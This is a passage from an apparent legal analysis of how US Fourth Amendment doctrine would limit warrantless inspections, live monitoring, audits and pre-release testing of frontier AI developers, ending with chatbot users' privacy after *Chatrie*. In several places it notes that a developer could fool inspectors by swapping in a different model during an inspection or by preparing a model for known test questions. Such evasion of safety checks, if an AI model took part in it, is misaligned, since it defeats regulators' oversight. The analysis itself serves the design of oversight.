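These two results are hard to reconcile, because a mine inspector could also get a warrant without telling the operator, as Justice Stewart pointed out in his dissent in *Dewey*. The best explanation is probably that Congress had an extensive record of deaths and injuries in mines and a specific finding about concealment, while Los Angeles had no evidence that hotels would regularly refuse officers if there were no ordinance. Legislators who want surprise inspections of AI companies should therefore collect evidence that companies could hide what inspectors need to see, and put their findings in the statute.

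### Whether AI inspectors can do without a warrant

There is a good case that AI inspections need to be unannounced. In 2015 American regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI developer could deceive inspectors far more easily by switching models during an inspection.

The need for surprise does not by itself justify inspecting without a warrant, though, because an agency can get a warrant in secret. If there are a dozen large frontier developers and each gets two inspections a year, the agency needs about 24 warrants a year. The Court was not persuaded that warrants would be unworkable for some 2,000 hotels, so it would probably doubt that they are unworkable for a dozen companies.

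A regulator would do better to rely on *Dewey* and ask the court to defer to a finding by Congress than to argue that getting warrants is too burdensome or slow. Inspecting the invented developer would require warrants from two courts, one for the offices in San Francisco and one for the servers in Texas, but two applications are not much of a burden. An agency may sometimes have to act within hours, but the separate exception for emergencies already covers the most urgent cases. I expect this condition to give an AI inspection law more trouble than the other two.

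The argument for skipping the warrant also depends on what inspectors want to see. A developer can replace a running model or change who has access to its weights within minutes. Old evaluation records are harder to alter, so a careful statute would allow unannounced visits only to check things that can change quickly, and would have inspectors subpoena the records.

### When inspectors find evidence of a crime

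Police may use even a sound inspection law to get around the need for a criminal warrant. Suppose prosecutors suspect the developer's finance chief of lying to investors about a failed safety test. They do not have probable cause, so they ask the AI regulator to bring forward its next inspection and look for the test results. The safety law is then a pretext, meaning an official reason that hides the real one.

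Courts do not usually consider an officer's motive for an otherwise lawful search. The Supreme Court noted in *Ashcroft v. al-Kidd* (2011) that administrative searches are an exception, because their lower standard depends on the government having a purpose other than collecting evidence of crime. Motives are hard to prove, so judges often look at how the inspectors behaved. In *Bruce v. Beary* (2007), about twenty officers, some with shotguns, surrounded a Florida body shop, lined up the employees and searched for eight hours under a law that allowed inspections of vehicle businesses. The Eleventh Circuit held that a jury could find the search unreasonable.

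In *Burger*, the Court allowed a good deal of overlap between regulation and policing. The inspectors were police officers, and the scheme was meant to reduce car theft. Justice Brennan argued in dissent that the officers could only have been looking for stolen goods, because Joseph Burger had no police book and so they had no records to compare with the vehicles.

The majority answered that a state may address the same problem through both regulation and criminal law. It accepted police as inspectors, partly because many states cannot afford a specialised agency. It also held that finding evidence of a crime during an otherwise proper inspection does not make the inspection unlawful, so prosecutors could use what the officers had found.

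An inspector may therefore tell the FBI if a check of who has opened the model weights, which the safety law allows, shows that an engineer sold a copy. If agents then want to read the engineer's private messages, they need a criminal warrant, because reading them has nothing to do with the safety inspection.

The engineer might not be able to keep the access log out of his trial even if a court later struck down the inspection law. In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), a detective searched a wrecking yard under a state statute that a federal judge held unconstitutional the next day. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the detective had reasonably relied on the statute. Anyone who doubts that an inspection law is constitutional therefore has good reason to challenge it before an inspection.

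### Live monitoring

A regulator might prefer a live feed of the developer's logs instead of two visits a year. The closest cases on continuous monitoring of this kind involve trucks, lobster boats and hired cars.

Federal rules limit how long truck drivers may work, and since December 2017 most long-haul drivers have had to record their hours with an electronic device connected to the engine, because paper logs are easy to falsify. The Seventh Circuit threw out an earlier version of the rule in 2011 because the agency had not adequately addressed the risk that trucking companies would use the devices to harass drivers. In 2016 the court upheld the revised rule under the Burger test. The devices record a truck's approximate location about once an hour and when the driver's status changes, and they do not send the government a continuous record of the truck's movements.

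Maine's lobster rule goes much further. Lobstermen with federal permits must carry a GPS device that reports their boat's position every minute the boat is in the water, even when it is docked or on a family trip. The main aim is to reduce the risk of right whales getting tangled in fishing lines, and the data also help officials estimate lobster stocks. Five lobstermen sued, and one, Frank Thompson, appealed.

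In *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), the First Circuit upheld Maine's rule for tracking lobster boats. To decide necessity, the judges asked only whether Maine needed to search without a warrant, not whether it needed a position every minute. Once a state shows that need, its method only has to serve its interest reasonably. The judges accepted that lobstermen might skew the data if they could switch the devices off or report their own positions. They found the rule an adequate substitute for a warrant because the device tracks every boat alike, collects one kind of information and leaves officials no choice about whom to track. They acknowledged that a continuous search strains the usual limits on how long a search may last.

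The decision is a weaker precedent than it appears. Maine conceded that the tracking was a search, and the lobstermen conceded that theirs was a closely regulated industry. The judges refused to let Thompson withdraw his concession on appeal, so they never decided which industries qualify. Like both sides, they also treated the tracking itself as the search, whereas the truck case concerned officials examining data the device had already recorded.

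The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, joined a small-business law centre in urging the Supreme Court to take the case. They argued that forcing an owner to carry and power a government device is a seizure of the boat, and that the exception for administrative searches does not cover seizures of this kind. They pointed out that a warrant for a tracking device lasts at most 45 days under federal rules and 60 under Maine law, and argued that tracking without an end date therefore cannot substitute for a warrant. They warned that, under the First Circuit's reading of necessity, an agency that needs some kind of warrantless inspection could choose any method, including continuous video.

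The warning about methods is the most persuasive. If necessity no longer limits the method, only the rules on time, place and scope are left to limit the inspection, and a court should apply them strictly. The comparison with tracking warrants is less exact, because police use those secretly against particular suspects, while Maine announced its rule to a whole trade. Still, it is fair to ask why the rule has no time limit.

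According to the docket for *Thompson v. Wilson* (2026), Maine at first waived its right to answer Thompson's petition, but the Supreme Court asked for a response on 3 June. The Maine Department of Marine Resources (2026) stressed the two concessions and told the justices that the device transmits only the boat's position, although Cato's brief claimed that it also collects audio. By late July both sides had filed their papers and the justices had not ruled on the petition. If the Court declined to hear the case, the decision would remain binding only in the First Circuit, which covers most of New England and Puerto Rico, and the refusal would not mean that the justices agreed with it.

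Other judges have been more wary of tracking. In the charter boat case, *Mexican Gulf Fishing*, the Fifth Circuit set aside a federal rule requiring hourly GPS reports because the court found that Congress had not authorised the requirement and that the agency had not properly answered the Fourth Amendment objections.

The most helpful recent case for the regulator concerns New York City's rules requiring ride-sharing companies to report the time, driver and location of each trip. Wheely, one of those companies, sued, and on 10 April 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon held that the rules did not impose an administrative search (Bloomberg Law, *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules*, 2026). If a feed is only a report, the regulator does not have to satisfy the Burger test.

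However, in 2019 another judge in the same court, Paul Engelmayer, blocked a New York City ordinance that required the home-rental companies Airbnb and HomeAway to hand over data on their listings every month. He ruled that it probably authorised unreasonable searches of the companies' records. Neither judge's decision binds the other, or any other court. Wheely's reports covered a few facts about trips in a licensed trade, so a feed of everything in an AI company's logs would be much closer to the Airbnb demand.

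A live feed would have the best chance of being upheld if it resembled the truck logs. The statute could list a few measurements, such as how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights, which version of the model is running, and how often its safety filters block a request. Every large developer would send the same figures from its own software, which would weaken the argument that the government had seized a developer's property by installing a device. The duty could end when the developer retires the model. A feed that included what users typed would no longer be comparable to a record of a truck's mileage.

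### The audits in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in July, would give the government regular information about AI companies without sending in federal inspectors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as being in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the introduced text as its latest version.

Section 4 covers developers that earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Under the text that the U.S. House received, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. Under Section 5, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

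The assessor reports at least every six months to an Under Secretary of Commerce. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, see whether the developer has made recommended corrections, or follow significant changes in risk. The hypothetical developer earned $6 billion last year, so it would have at least one audit and two assessments a year if it has spent enough on AI.

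Both sections give the outside reviewers access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for their work. Developers may impose security rules, and in the yearly audit they may forbid copying or require the auditor to read files on the developer's premises. Although the developer chooses and hires the reviewer in each case, the statute compels the review, and under section 5 the Under Secretary and the Attorney General may demand the full assessment and its supporting materials. A court would therefore probably treat the assessments as government searches, following *Skinner*, the railway drug-testing case.

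Section 4 is less clear about whether officials receive the unredacted audit report. One provision gives them a redacted copy, but another requires a developer that redacts a published document to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. Congress should specify which version officials receive, because that affects how closely the audit resembles an official inspection.

The bill resembles the mine statute in several respects. It applies to one small industry and sets a minimum frequency for assessments. The extra assessments after an incident or a recommended correction are like the return visits to mines with violations. If a developer refuses an assessment, no one may enter by force, and the Attorney General has to sue.

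The bill is further from *Dewey* on standards. Mine operators could look up the rules that inspectors would apply. Under the FRONTIER Act, the test is whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, and two honest assessors could easily disagree. Regulations that the Under Secretary must issue within 180 days might make the test more precise. The power to order an assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings also needs a limit, because an official could use it repeatedly against one unpopular company. Los Angeles lost partly because its officers had that kind of discretion.

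Little in sections 4 and 5 depends on surprise, so a court would have difficulty finding that the government needs to act without a warrant. The bill's defenders may not need the closely regulated exception, however, if the penalty provisions let a developer get a ruling before it is penalized for refusing.

A developer that denies access faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If the invented developer refused a demand and a court took 90 days to reject its objections, the developer could owe $90 million, or 1.5% of a year's revenue. As with the Illinois audit penalties, a judge would hear the objections before the developer paid anything. But the penalty would grow from the day the developer refused, and that may be unconstitutional under *Patel*.

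The government could cite *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), in which the Supreme Court accepted daily penalties under the mine statute because operators did not have to pay until a commission and an appeals court had reviewed the penalties. The developer could cite *Ex parte Young* (1908), which condemned penalties so severe that companies would not dare to test a law in court. A developer could also sue for a ruling before refusing a demand, although that is harder when the demand arrives without warning. A court would probably uphold the duty to undergo assessments but decline to penalize a developer for the days it spent contesting a demand in good faith. Congress could remove the doubt by pausing the penalty during the dispute.

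The Attorney General, who oversees federal prosecutions, can request an assessor's supporting materials, and neither section restricts what prosecutors may do with them. The bill should bar the Justice Department from requesting an extra assessment to help a criminal case.

### Two drafts that would fail

A legislator in a hurry might write something like this:

> Any officer of the Department may, at any reasonable time, enter any place where a person develops or uses artificial intelligence and inspect any record or system there. Refusing an officer is a misdemeanour.

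This draft combines the faults of the workplace safety law in *Barlow's* with those of the hotel ordinance. It covers almost every business, and the officer decides whom to visit and what to read. The word "reasonable" does not limit the officer enough. The workplace statute required inspectors to act "within reasonable limits and in a reasonable manner", and the Court still found their discretion almost unlimited. Under this draft, an officer could ask to see the bicycle shop's spare room and arrest the owner for refusing.

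The following draft is more careful about whom it covers:

> Every large frontier developer shall give the Office a continuous connection to all of its logs. The Office may search them for evidence of any violation of law, and shall share them with law enforcement agencies on request.

It applies to one industry and treats every company in it alike. After *Thompson*, its continuous operation would not necessarily make it unconstitutional either. But "all of its logs" sets no limit on scope, and "any violation of law" would let officials look for tax fraud or drug dealing in a system that Congress set up to prevent disasters. Since law enforcement agencies could get the logs on request, a judge would probably conclude that the connection was mainly a tool for criminal investigation.

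### A clause that should survive

The clause below is for a federal statute that already defines "large frontier developer" and "critical safety incident" and sets the security and testing rules that inspectors would check compliance with. The table divides the clause into phrases and names the case each phrase addresses.

| Text of the clause | Case it answers |
|---|---|
| "To prevent accidents and attacks that could kill many people, the Office shall inspect every large frontier developer" | *Dewey*: a substantial interest. *Barlow's*: one industry, not every employer |
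| "twice in each calendar year, and once more within 30 days after a critical safety incident." | *Dewey*: a fixed frequency. *Patel*: officers could choose any hotel |
| "The Office shall give no advance notice, because a developer can change a running model within minutes." | *Dewey*: Congress explained why inspectors needed surprise |
| "Inspectors shall visit between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days and finish within five days." | *Burger*: business hours only |
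| "They may run published tests on the models in use, and examine the controls and access logs that protect the weights." | *Burger*: a short list of things to inspect |
| "The Office may obtain older records only by subpoena." | *Lone Steer* and *Patel*: a subpoena is enough for records |
| "If a developer refuses, inspectors shall not use force. The Office may ask a federal court for an order, and the court may protect trade secrets." | *Colonnade*: no authority to break the lock. *Dewey*: a court hears special concerns |
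| "Until the court rules, the developer shall preserve its logs and a copy of each model in use, and no penalty for refusing shall accrue." | *Patel*: protecting the register, and review before penalties |
| "No official may order, time or extend an inspection to gather evidence for a criminal case. Inspectors may report evidence of a crime that they find while doing work that this section allows." | *Burger*: lawful discoveries, but no pretext |

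If developers know all the test questions in advance, they can prepare the model for them, so the Office could publish the subjects and the method but keep the individual questions secret. A mine operator similarly knows the safety standards but not which tunnel the inspector will enter first.

The clause would probably survive even if a court held that frontier developers are not closely regulated. Inspectors would enter only with consent or under a court order, which would in practice serve as an inspection warrant. The law would specify every site in advance, and a developer could object without risking a fine.

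Under this arrangement, a determined developer could keep inspectors out until the judge ruled, and the copy it preserved might not show how the model had behaved in real use. Congress could instead impose a modest civil penalty starting from the first refusal, as the mine statute did. That would discourage delay, but the penalty would be valid only if a court accepted that frontier AI is closely regulated.

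## What the checkpoint cases allow

A regulator who cannot persuade a court that frontier AI is a closely regulated industry might still rely on the cases about police checkpoints. A checkpoint is a fixed point where officials briefly stop everyone who passes, or everyone selected by a set rule. Police may use one to look for drunk drivers without a warrant or any reason to suspect a particular motorist. By analogy, a regulator might claim the power to test every powerful model before release, or to audit a random sample of the businesses that use AI. The Supreme Court has allowed some checkpoints and forbidden others, and its reasoning only partly supports such a claim.

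### The balancing test

Stopping a car is a seizure even if the stop lasts only a few seconds, so it must be reasonable. Judges decide whether it is by weighing three factors the Court listed in *Brown v. Texas* (1979), a case about a pedestrian stop: how serious the public problem is, how much the stop helps solve it, and how severely it interferes with the individual's liberty. In judging interference, they consider how long the stop lasts, what officers do, and how much the stop would alarm a law-abiding driver.

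### Immigration, licences and drunk drivers

In *United States v. Martinez-Fuerte* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered permanent Border Patrol checkpoints, including one on Interstate 5 near San Clemente, California, 66 road miles north of the Mexican border. Agents there slowed every northbound car almost to a halt, looked at the people inside and waved nearly all of them on. They sent a few cars to a side area, where questions about citizenship took three to five minutes on average. The Court noted that roughly 146,000 vehicles passed through over eight days in 1974. Agents sent 820 aside and found 725 deportable people in 171 vehicles, which was 0.12% of all vehicles and about a fifth of those sent aside.

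The Court upheld the stops without requiring a warrant or suspicion. Traffic was too heavy for agents to study each car, and without checkpoints the highway would have given smugglers a quick route inland. Motorists could find out where the checkpoints were. Supervisors chose the sites, and agents in the field could stop only the cars that came past. But the Court limited its ruling to brief questioning, and agents still needed consent or probable cause to search a car.

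The checkpoint was less even-handed than this reasoning suggests, because agents decided for themselves which cars to send aside. The Court accepted this even assuming that they chose largely by apparent Mexican ancestry. Justice Brennan predicted in dissent that Mexican Americans would bear the burden of these unguided choices. An AI regulator could cite the ruling to defend picking a few developers for closer questioning on a hunch, but that would be unwise, since courts in later cases have put much more weight on limiting officials' discretion.

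*Delaware v. Prouse* (1979) arose from a 1976 stop in which a Delaware patrolman pulled over a car without having seen any violation, because he "saw the car in the area and wasn't answering any complaints". The Supreme Court held that police may not stop an individual car just to check the driver's licence and registration without reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that suggest a violation. Delaware had offered no data showing that spot checks caught unlicensed drivers, and the Court assumed that officers would find more of them by stopping people for traffic violations. It objected most strongly to the patrolman's unlimited choice of whom to stop.

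Delaware could still question all oncoming traffic at a roadblock, and the Court said it was not casting doubt on weigh stations for trucks. Justice Blackmun, in a concurring opinion that one other justice joined, added that he assumed police could also stop every tenth car. His remark is the closest these cases come to supporting audits of a random sample of AI deployments.

Justice Rehnquist, the only dissenter in *Prouse*, accused the majority of turning the adage "misery loves company" into constitutional law. He had a point, because a stop is no shorter for a driver when the police also stop everyone else. The majority thought that drivers are less alarmed when they can see other cars stopping. A better reason for requiring officers to stop everyone is that it prevents them from singling out people they dislike.

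Michigan designed its drunk-driving checkpoints with *Prouse* in mind. A committee wrote guidelines on where to set them up and how to run them, and officers had to stop every vehicle. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Michigan Dept. of State Police v. Sitz* (1990) concerned the only checkpoint the state had run, which lasted 75 minutes in Saginaw County. Officers stopped 126 vehicles for an average of 25 seconds each. They arrested two drunk drivers, one of whom had driven through without stopping, for a detection rate of 1.6%. An expert witness put the rate in other states at about 1%.

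The Michigan courts had found that such checkpoints were ineffective, but the Supreme Court ruled for the state police. It held that officials who answer to the public, and who know how many officers they can spare, may choose among reasonable methods. It also pointed out that it had upheld the San Clemente checkpoint, which had a lower detection rate. Justice Stevens, dissenting, cited Maryland, where police had stopped 41,000 motorists at 125 checkpoints and arrested 143, or 0.3%. Maryland had also found that alcohol-related accidents fell by 10% in a county that used checkpoints and by 11% in a county that did not.

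*Sitz* makes the effectiveness requirement easy to meet. An AI regulator would need some evidence that its tests found problems, and testing would have to be a reasonable choice, but the regulator would not have to prove that the tests prevent more harm than some other policy.

### Looking for crime and looking for witnesses

In 1998, Indianapolis police set up six roadblocks to look for illegal drugs. They stopped 1,161 vehicles and arrested 104 people, a detection rate of 9%, or 4.7% for drug crimes alone. Each stop lasted two to three minutes, officers had no choice about which cars to stop, and a drug-sniffing dog was walked around each car. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless held the roadblocks unconstitutional in *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) because their primary purpose was to find evidence of ordinary crime.

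The Court answered the city's argument that drugs are a grave problem by saying that gravity alone does not determine which methods police may use. A sobriety roadblock directly addresses the danger that drunk drivers pose to others on the road, whereas drug dealers merely happen to travel by car. Checking licences as well did not make the programme lawful, since police could then justify almost any roadblock by adding a licence check. The Court allowed for emergency roadblocks, such as one to prevent an imminent terrorist attack.

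When a regulator tests whether a frontier model can help someone attack a power grid, the danger it is checking for comes from the model itself, just as the danger of drunk driving comes from the car on the road. If the regulator instead scans what users type to catch drug dealers, it is using the model as a convenient place to look for criminals, as Indianapolis used its roads. A statute that authorized both could be held unconstitutional if a court concluded that its main purpose was to find criminals.

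In *Illinois v. Lidster* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a checkpoint at which police sought information about a crime they did not suspect the drivers of committing. A hit-and-run driver had killed a 70-year-old cyclist in Lombard, Illinois. About a week later, at the same place and time of night, officers stopped each car for 10 to 15 seconds, asked whether the occupants had seen anything, and handed out a flyer. The Court found the stops reasonable under the *Brown* test because the crime was serious, the police had matched the stops to its time and place, and the delay was brief. Three justices would have sent the case back to the Illinois courts, partly because police might have done as well by leaving flyers on employees' cars nearby.

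After an attack by AI agents of unknown origin, a regulator could rely on *Lidster* to briefly ask every frontier developer whether its logs show the pattern that investigators found on the victim's network. But the police in that case did not force anyone to answer, so a regulator that wants the logs would still need a subpoena.

### Special needs, from railways to airports

Apart from road checkpoints, the closest cases are those on special needs. In *Skinner*, the Court allowed drug and alcohol tests of railway workers without suspicion because an impaired engineer can cause a disaster before anyone notices the impairment, and because alcohol disappears from the blood while officials look for a reason to suspect someone. The Court also reasoned that heavy regulation of railways reduced workers' expectation of privacy. According to Justia, the Court extended this reasoning from business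 premises to urine tests "without acknowledging the magnitude of the leap".

The railway rules are a useful model for tests after an AI incident. Congress could require every developer to undergo the same test after any critical safety incident that meets a published definition. Officials would then have no choice about whom to test. Logs that expire within days are a reason to test quickly, just as alcohol disappearing from the blood is.

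In *Treasury Employees v. Von Raab* (1989), decided the same day as *Skinner*, the Court upheld drug tests for customs officers who sought jobs that involved stopping drug smugglers or carrying guns. Only 5 of about 3,600 employees had tested positive, but the majority said that a low rate does not make a programme unreasonable where the possible harm is great and the tests may also deter drug use.

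A later case, *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), set a limit. The Court struck down a Georgia law that required candidates for certain state offices to pass a drug test. Georgia had no evidence of a drug problem among its officials, and candidates could choose the test date within a 30-day period, so most drug users could abstain beforehand. The Court said that the danger must be "substantial and real". Recent incidents at AI companies would help a regulator show this for frontier models, but not for a chatbot that answers questions about bicycle parts. A safety test would have the same weakness as Georgia's drug test if the developer knew its date and questions in advance.

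In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital tested some pregnant patients for cocaine and passed positive results to the police. The hospital said it wanted to get the women into treatment, but the Court held the tests unconstitutional because their immediate aim was to gather evidence for the police, who had helped to design the programme. An AI safety agency that routinely sent its results to prosecutors would face the same objection, even if it sincerely wanted safer models. This resembles the concern about pretext in regulatory inspections, except that in Charleston the policy itself was at fault.

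Airport screening is the checkpoint most like a safety gate for AI, because officials screen everyone before boarding, by the same method, to prevent a disaster. *Edmond* did not affect these searches, and in *Von Raab* the Court used them to show that a search can be reasonable even if it almost never finds anything. Over 15 years, screeners had checked more than 9.5 billion passengers and found about 42,000 firearms, or one for every 226,000 people. The Court did not think the government had to show a danger at each airport.

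Lower courts have explained the limits of airport searches in more detail. In *United States v. Edwards* (1974), the Second Circuit stressed that travellers have notice of the search and can avoid it by not flying. In *United States v. Hartwell* (2006), the Third Circuit applied the *Brown* test and approved of screening that became more intrusive only when an earlier step gave a reason, such as a beep from the metal detector. Screeners may look for weapons and explosives but may not read a passenger's diary to learn about her politics.

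### What an AI checkpoint would look like

*Certified Safe* (2024) is a detailed proposal for an AI gate that borrows from the way federal officials certify new types of aircraft. A developer would need approval for any model it plans to train with more than a set amount of computing power. The regulator would authorise training, agree on a list of safety requirements, and check the results of experiments before the developer could release the model. The hypothetical frontier developer would go through the same steps as every other company above the threshold.

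A required test for AI models above a set threshold has the features that the Supreme Court approved of in *Martinez-Fuerte* and *Sitz*. Every model above the threshold faces the test, officials cannot choose their targets, developers know about the test years in advance, and its purpose is to prevent disasters. The regulator could also copy airport screening by giving every model a short set of automated tests and looking more closely only at models that score above a published level.

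The comparison with checkpoints is much weaker on intrusion. *Certified Safe* says that Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject a new drug under a 1938 law, and extended this to 180 days in 1962. A 60-day review is about 200,000 times as long as the average stop in Saginaw County. Whether the government may hold back a product for that long depends mainly on due process, but a court weighing reasonableness would also count the delay against the regulator. Congress could shorten the delay by having officials test a model while the developer runs its own pre-release tests.

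Inspecting an AI system also differs in kind from a checkpoint stop, where officials may stop cars, ask questions and look through the windows. In *United States v. Ortiz* (1975), the Court held that agents at the San Clemente checkpoint could not open a car's trunk without consent or probable cause. Reading a developer's logs or copying its model weights is more like opening the trunk than looking through the window. The Court has also given people less privacy in their cars than in buildings, partly because cars travel on public roads in plain view. A developer's internal version of a model runs on private servers, out of public view.

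A regulator might try to get around this by designing a test that reveals very little. The Court did not treat the dog sniff in *Edmond* as a search, because it showed only whether drugs were present. An automated test could run on the developer's own computers and tell the government only whether the model passed. That would intrude far less than a team of inspectors. But it is not quite like a dog sniff, because a model that fails a hacking test may be lawful, while a company has no right to possess illegal drugs. The result could also be commercially sensitive.

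A more basic problem is that the Court in *Patel* required that hotels get a chance to object before any penalty, even though it assumed that the searches of their registers served a special need other than criminal investigation. A business therefore does not lose that protection merely because officials have a safety purpose and treat everyone alike. The best authority for requiring approval before release is probably the passage on licensing in *See*, rather than any roadblock case. Under a licensing scheme, a developer that wants approval could run published tests itself and submit the results, much as a drug company does.

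*Certified Safe* admits that its gate might not work well. A developer could use a dangerous model internally without ever applying for release, and a threshold based on computing power might catch safe models. Researchers also need better experiments for showing that a model is safe. Under *Sitz*, these doubts probably would not make the gate unconstitutional, but they would count more against it if it delayed a release by months.

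### Auditing deployments at random

A check at release does not show how hospitals and shops use AI afterwards. Suppose a state has a register of 10,000 AI deployments, 1% of which are breaking a safety rule, and an agency audits 300 chosen at random. On average, the agency would find 300 × 0.01 = 3 violations. The chance that all 300 audits find nothing is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the agency has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

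The agency is more likely to find some violator than to catch any particular one. Each violator has only a 3% chance of an audit that year, and if only 10 deployments were breaking the rule, the chance of finding even one would fall to about 26%. The audits are more useful for measuring how common violations are. If all 300 found no violations, the agency could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of deployments were breaking the rule. It could then answer the complaint in *Prouse* that the state had no data.

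The table compares the example with programmes that courts have judged.

| Programme | People or vehicles checked | Finds | Rate | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Clemente checkpoint | 146,000 | 171 vehicles | 0.12% | Upheld |
| Customs drug tests | 3,600 | 5 | 0.14% | Upheld |
| Saginaw sobriety checkpoint | 126 | 2 | 1.6% | Upheld |
| Indianapolis drug roadblocks | 1,161 | 104 | 9% | Struck down |
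| Random AI audits (invented) | 300 | 3 | 1% | Undecided |

A court that followed *Sitz* would probably call a 1% rate effective enough, but the intrusion would be harder to justify. At Saginaw, the 126 stops took about 53 minutes of motorists' time, or 26 minutes for each arrest. If each AI audit occupied one employee for two eight-hour days, the 300 audits would take 4,800 hours, or 1,600 hours for each violation found. The bicycle shop would lose half its staff for two days, and the audit would probably find nothing wrong with its chatbot.

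The agency can improve the ratio by auditing less deeply, for instance by testing public chatbots over the internet, which requires no search power. It can also choose its targets better. *Administrative Regulation of Programmatic Policing* (Slobogin 2023) explains that the American Law Institute's principles for policing accept three ways of choosing whom to check without suspicion: everyone in the target group, a random or neutral selection, or a subgroup that officials have a sound basis for thinking riskier. Suppose that 1,000 of the deployments are in hospitals, and that these include 50 of the 100 violations. If the agency drew all 300 audits from the hospitals, it would expect to find 15 violations instead of 3. It would have to publish its reason for choosing hospitals before the draw, to limit officials' discretion.

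Even with a well-designed draw, the agency would probably still need a warrant when a business refuses to let an inspector in. The draw would be more useful as the neutral plan a judge could rely on to issue that warrant.

### Whether fair rules can replace suspicion

Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University who helped to draft the American Law Institute's principles, would go further. His main example is a Baltimore programme in which aircraft photographed about 32 square miles of the city once a second during the day for six months from May 2020. Police used the pictures to trace people and cars to and from the scenes of violent crimes. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit held, by eight votes to seven, that the programme violated the Fourth Amendment because police had no warrant.

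Slobogin objects that a warrant depends on suspicion of someone, while the aircraft recorded everybody before police had a suspect. He thinks the real fault lay with the city council, which never authorised the programme, and with the police, who never put their rules through formal public comment. He would drop the requirements of a warrant and probable cause if a statute authorised the programme, the public could comment on published draft rules, a court could check the agency's reasons, and officials applied the rules evenly.

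His proposal suits random AI audits fairly well. A legislature would have to approve them, and the agency would have to explain in public why it needed 300 audits rather than 30. He also argues that rules which burden powerful people along with everyone else are likely to stay moderate, because the powerful will complain. That protection would help the bicycle shop if large companies faced the same audits.

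However, in *Barlow's* the Court required warrants even though Congress had authorised the workplace inspections and the agency already made rules through public comment. Uniform rules also cannot deal with every company's objections. A demand for a year of logs might be harmless for most deployments but expose patients' scans at the hospital, and a judge who hears the hospital's objection before the inspection can narrow the demand. The Fourth Circuit's majority also reasoned that once the government has collected records about everyone, it can use them to reconstruct anyone's movements, and this concern applies to AI logs. Good rules on access reduce this danger but do not remove it.

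Eve Brensike Primus, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued in *Disentangling Administrative Searches* (2011) that courts have confused two kinds of search. In a dragnet, officials stop or search everyone in a place or activity, as at a roadblock. Primus would have courts ask whether searches based on suspicion would work instead, and whether the intrusion is small. The other kind is a search of someone in a special group with less privacy, such as school pupils or people on probation. Early cases let officials search people in these groups with less than probable cause but usually still required some reason to suspect the individual. By mixing the two kinds, she argues, the Court has weakened the safeguards for both. It has allowed dragnets because the people in them supposedly have little privacy, and it has allowed searches of special groups without any suspicion.

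*Skinner* illustrates Primus's complaint, since the Court relied on railway workers' reduced privacy to justify testing whole crews. A regulator would be reasoning similarly if it argued that it may test all frontier developers without suspicion because government regulation leaves them little privacy. Under Primus's approach, a court would treat the tests as a dragnet and ask why incident reports, complaints and whistle-blowers were not enough.

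For frontier models, the regulator can reasonably reply that developers themselves often do not know what a new model can do until someone tests it, so a rule that required suspicion would leave the least understood models unexamined. That reply satisfies Primus's test for dragnets, but her division settles less for companies than for people, because the dozen or so frontier developers are both a small group under special regulation and, at a release gate, everyone who passes. The reply is weaker for the 10,000 deployments, because a hospital's staff can see when its model misses a bleed and can report it. An agency that wants random audits of deployers should therefore first collect examples of serious faults that nobody reported.

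## User conversations, trade secrets and free speech

A regulator that can lawfully inspect the frontier developer, by warrant, subpoena or statute, must still respect other rights. The developer's users may have privacy rights in what they typed, and the Fifth Amendment may require the government to pay if it discloses the developer's trade secrets. The First Amendment limits officials' power to make a company write something or to target it for its views.

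### Whether a chatbot's users can expect privacy

In *United States v. Miller*, the Supreme Court held that bank customers have no Fourth Amendment protection for the records their banks keep on them. If this third-party doctrine also covered chatbots, users could not object under the Fourth Amendment when an inspector read their conversations.

The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where police investigating robberies obtained a suspect's phone location records from his wireless carriers. The records revealed far more about him than bank slips would have, and he had not really chosen to share them, because a phone creates them whenever it connects to the network. The Court called its ruling narrow and did not decide whether police could freely obtain less than seven days of records.

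The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. In 2019 a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which required Google to report the phones that were within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them location data without names for 19 users, then more data for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. Six justices agreed that police had searched Chatrie, although the data covered only two hours of his movements.

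The government argued that Chatrie had voluntarily shared his location by turning on an optional Google service. The majority replied that people have to turn on nearly everything they use on a phone, and do not give up their privacy by doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do". The Court left it to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Chatbot conversations have a good claim to the same protection. The Court compared Google's location records to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. A conversation about an illness or a failing marriage can reveal more about someone than two hours of their movements. The government could answer that a chatbot user is writing to the company's own system, while an email provider only carries messages to other people. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, notes that in 2025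 Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally cannot expect privacy in unprotected Google searches, which are also messages to a company's system.

In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* found no federal decision on whether chatbot users can expect privacy. After *Chatrie*, a court would probably protect what users type, but perhaps not their names, payment details or login times, which are closer to the bank records in *Miller*. Investigators already seek warrants for some conversations. In September 2025, federal agents got one requiring OpenAI to identify a suspect who had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

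### Whether users lose privacy along with the company

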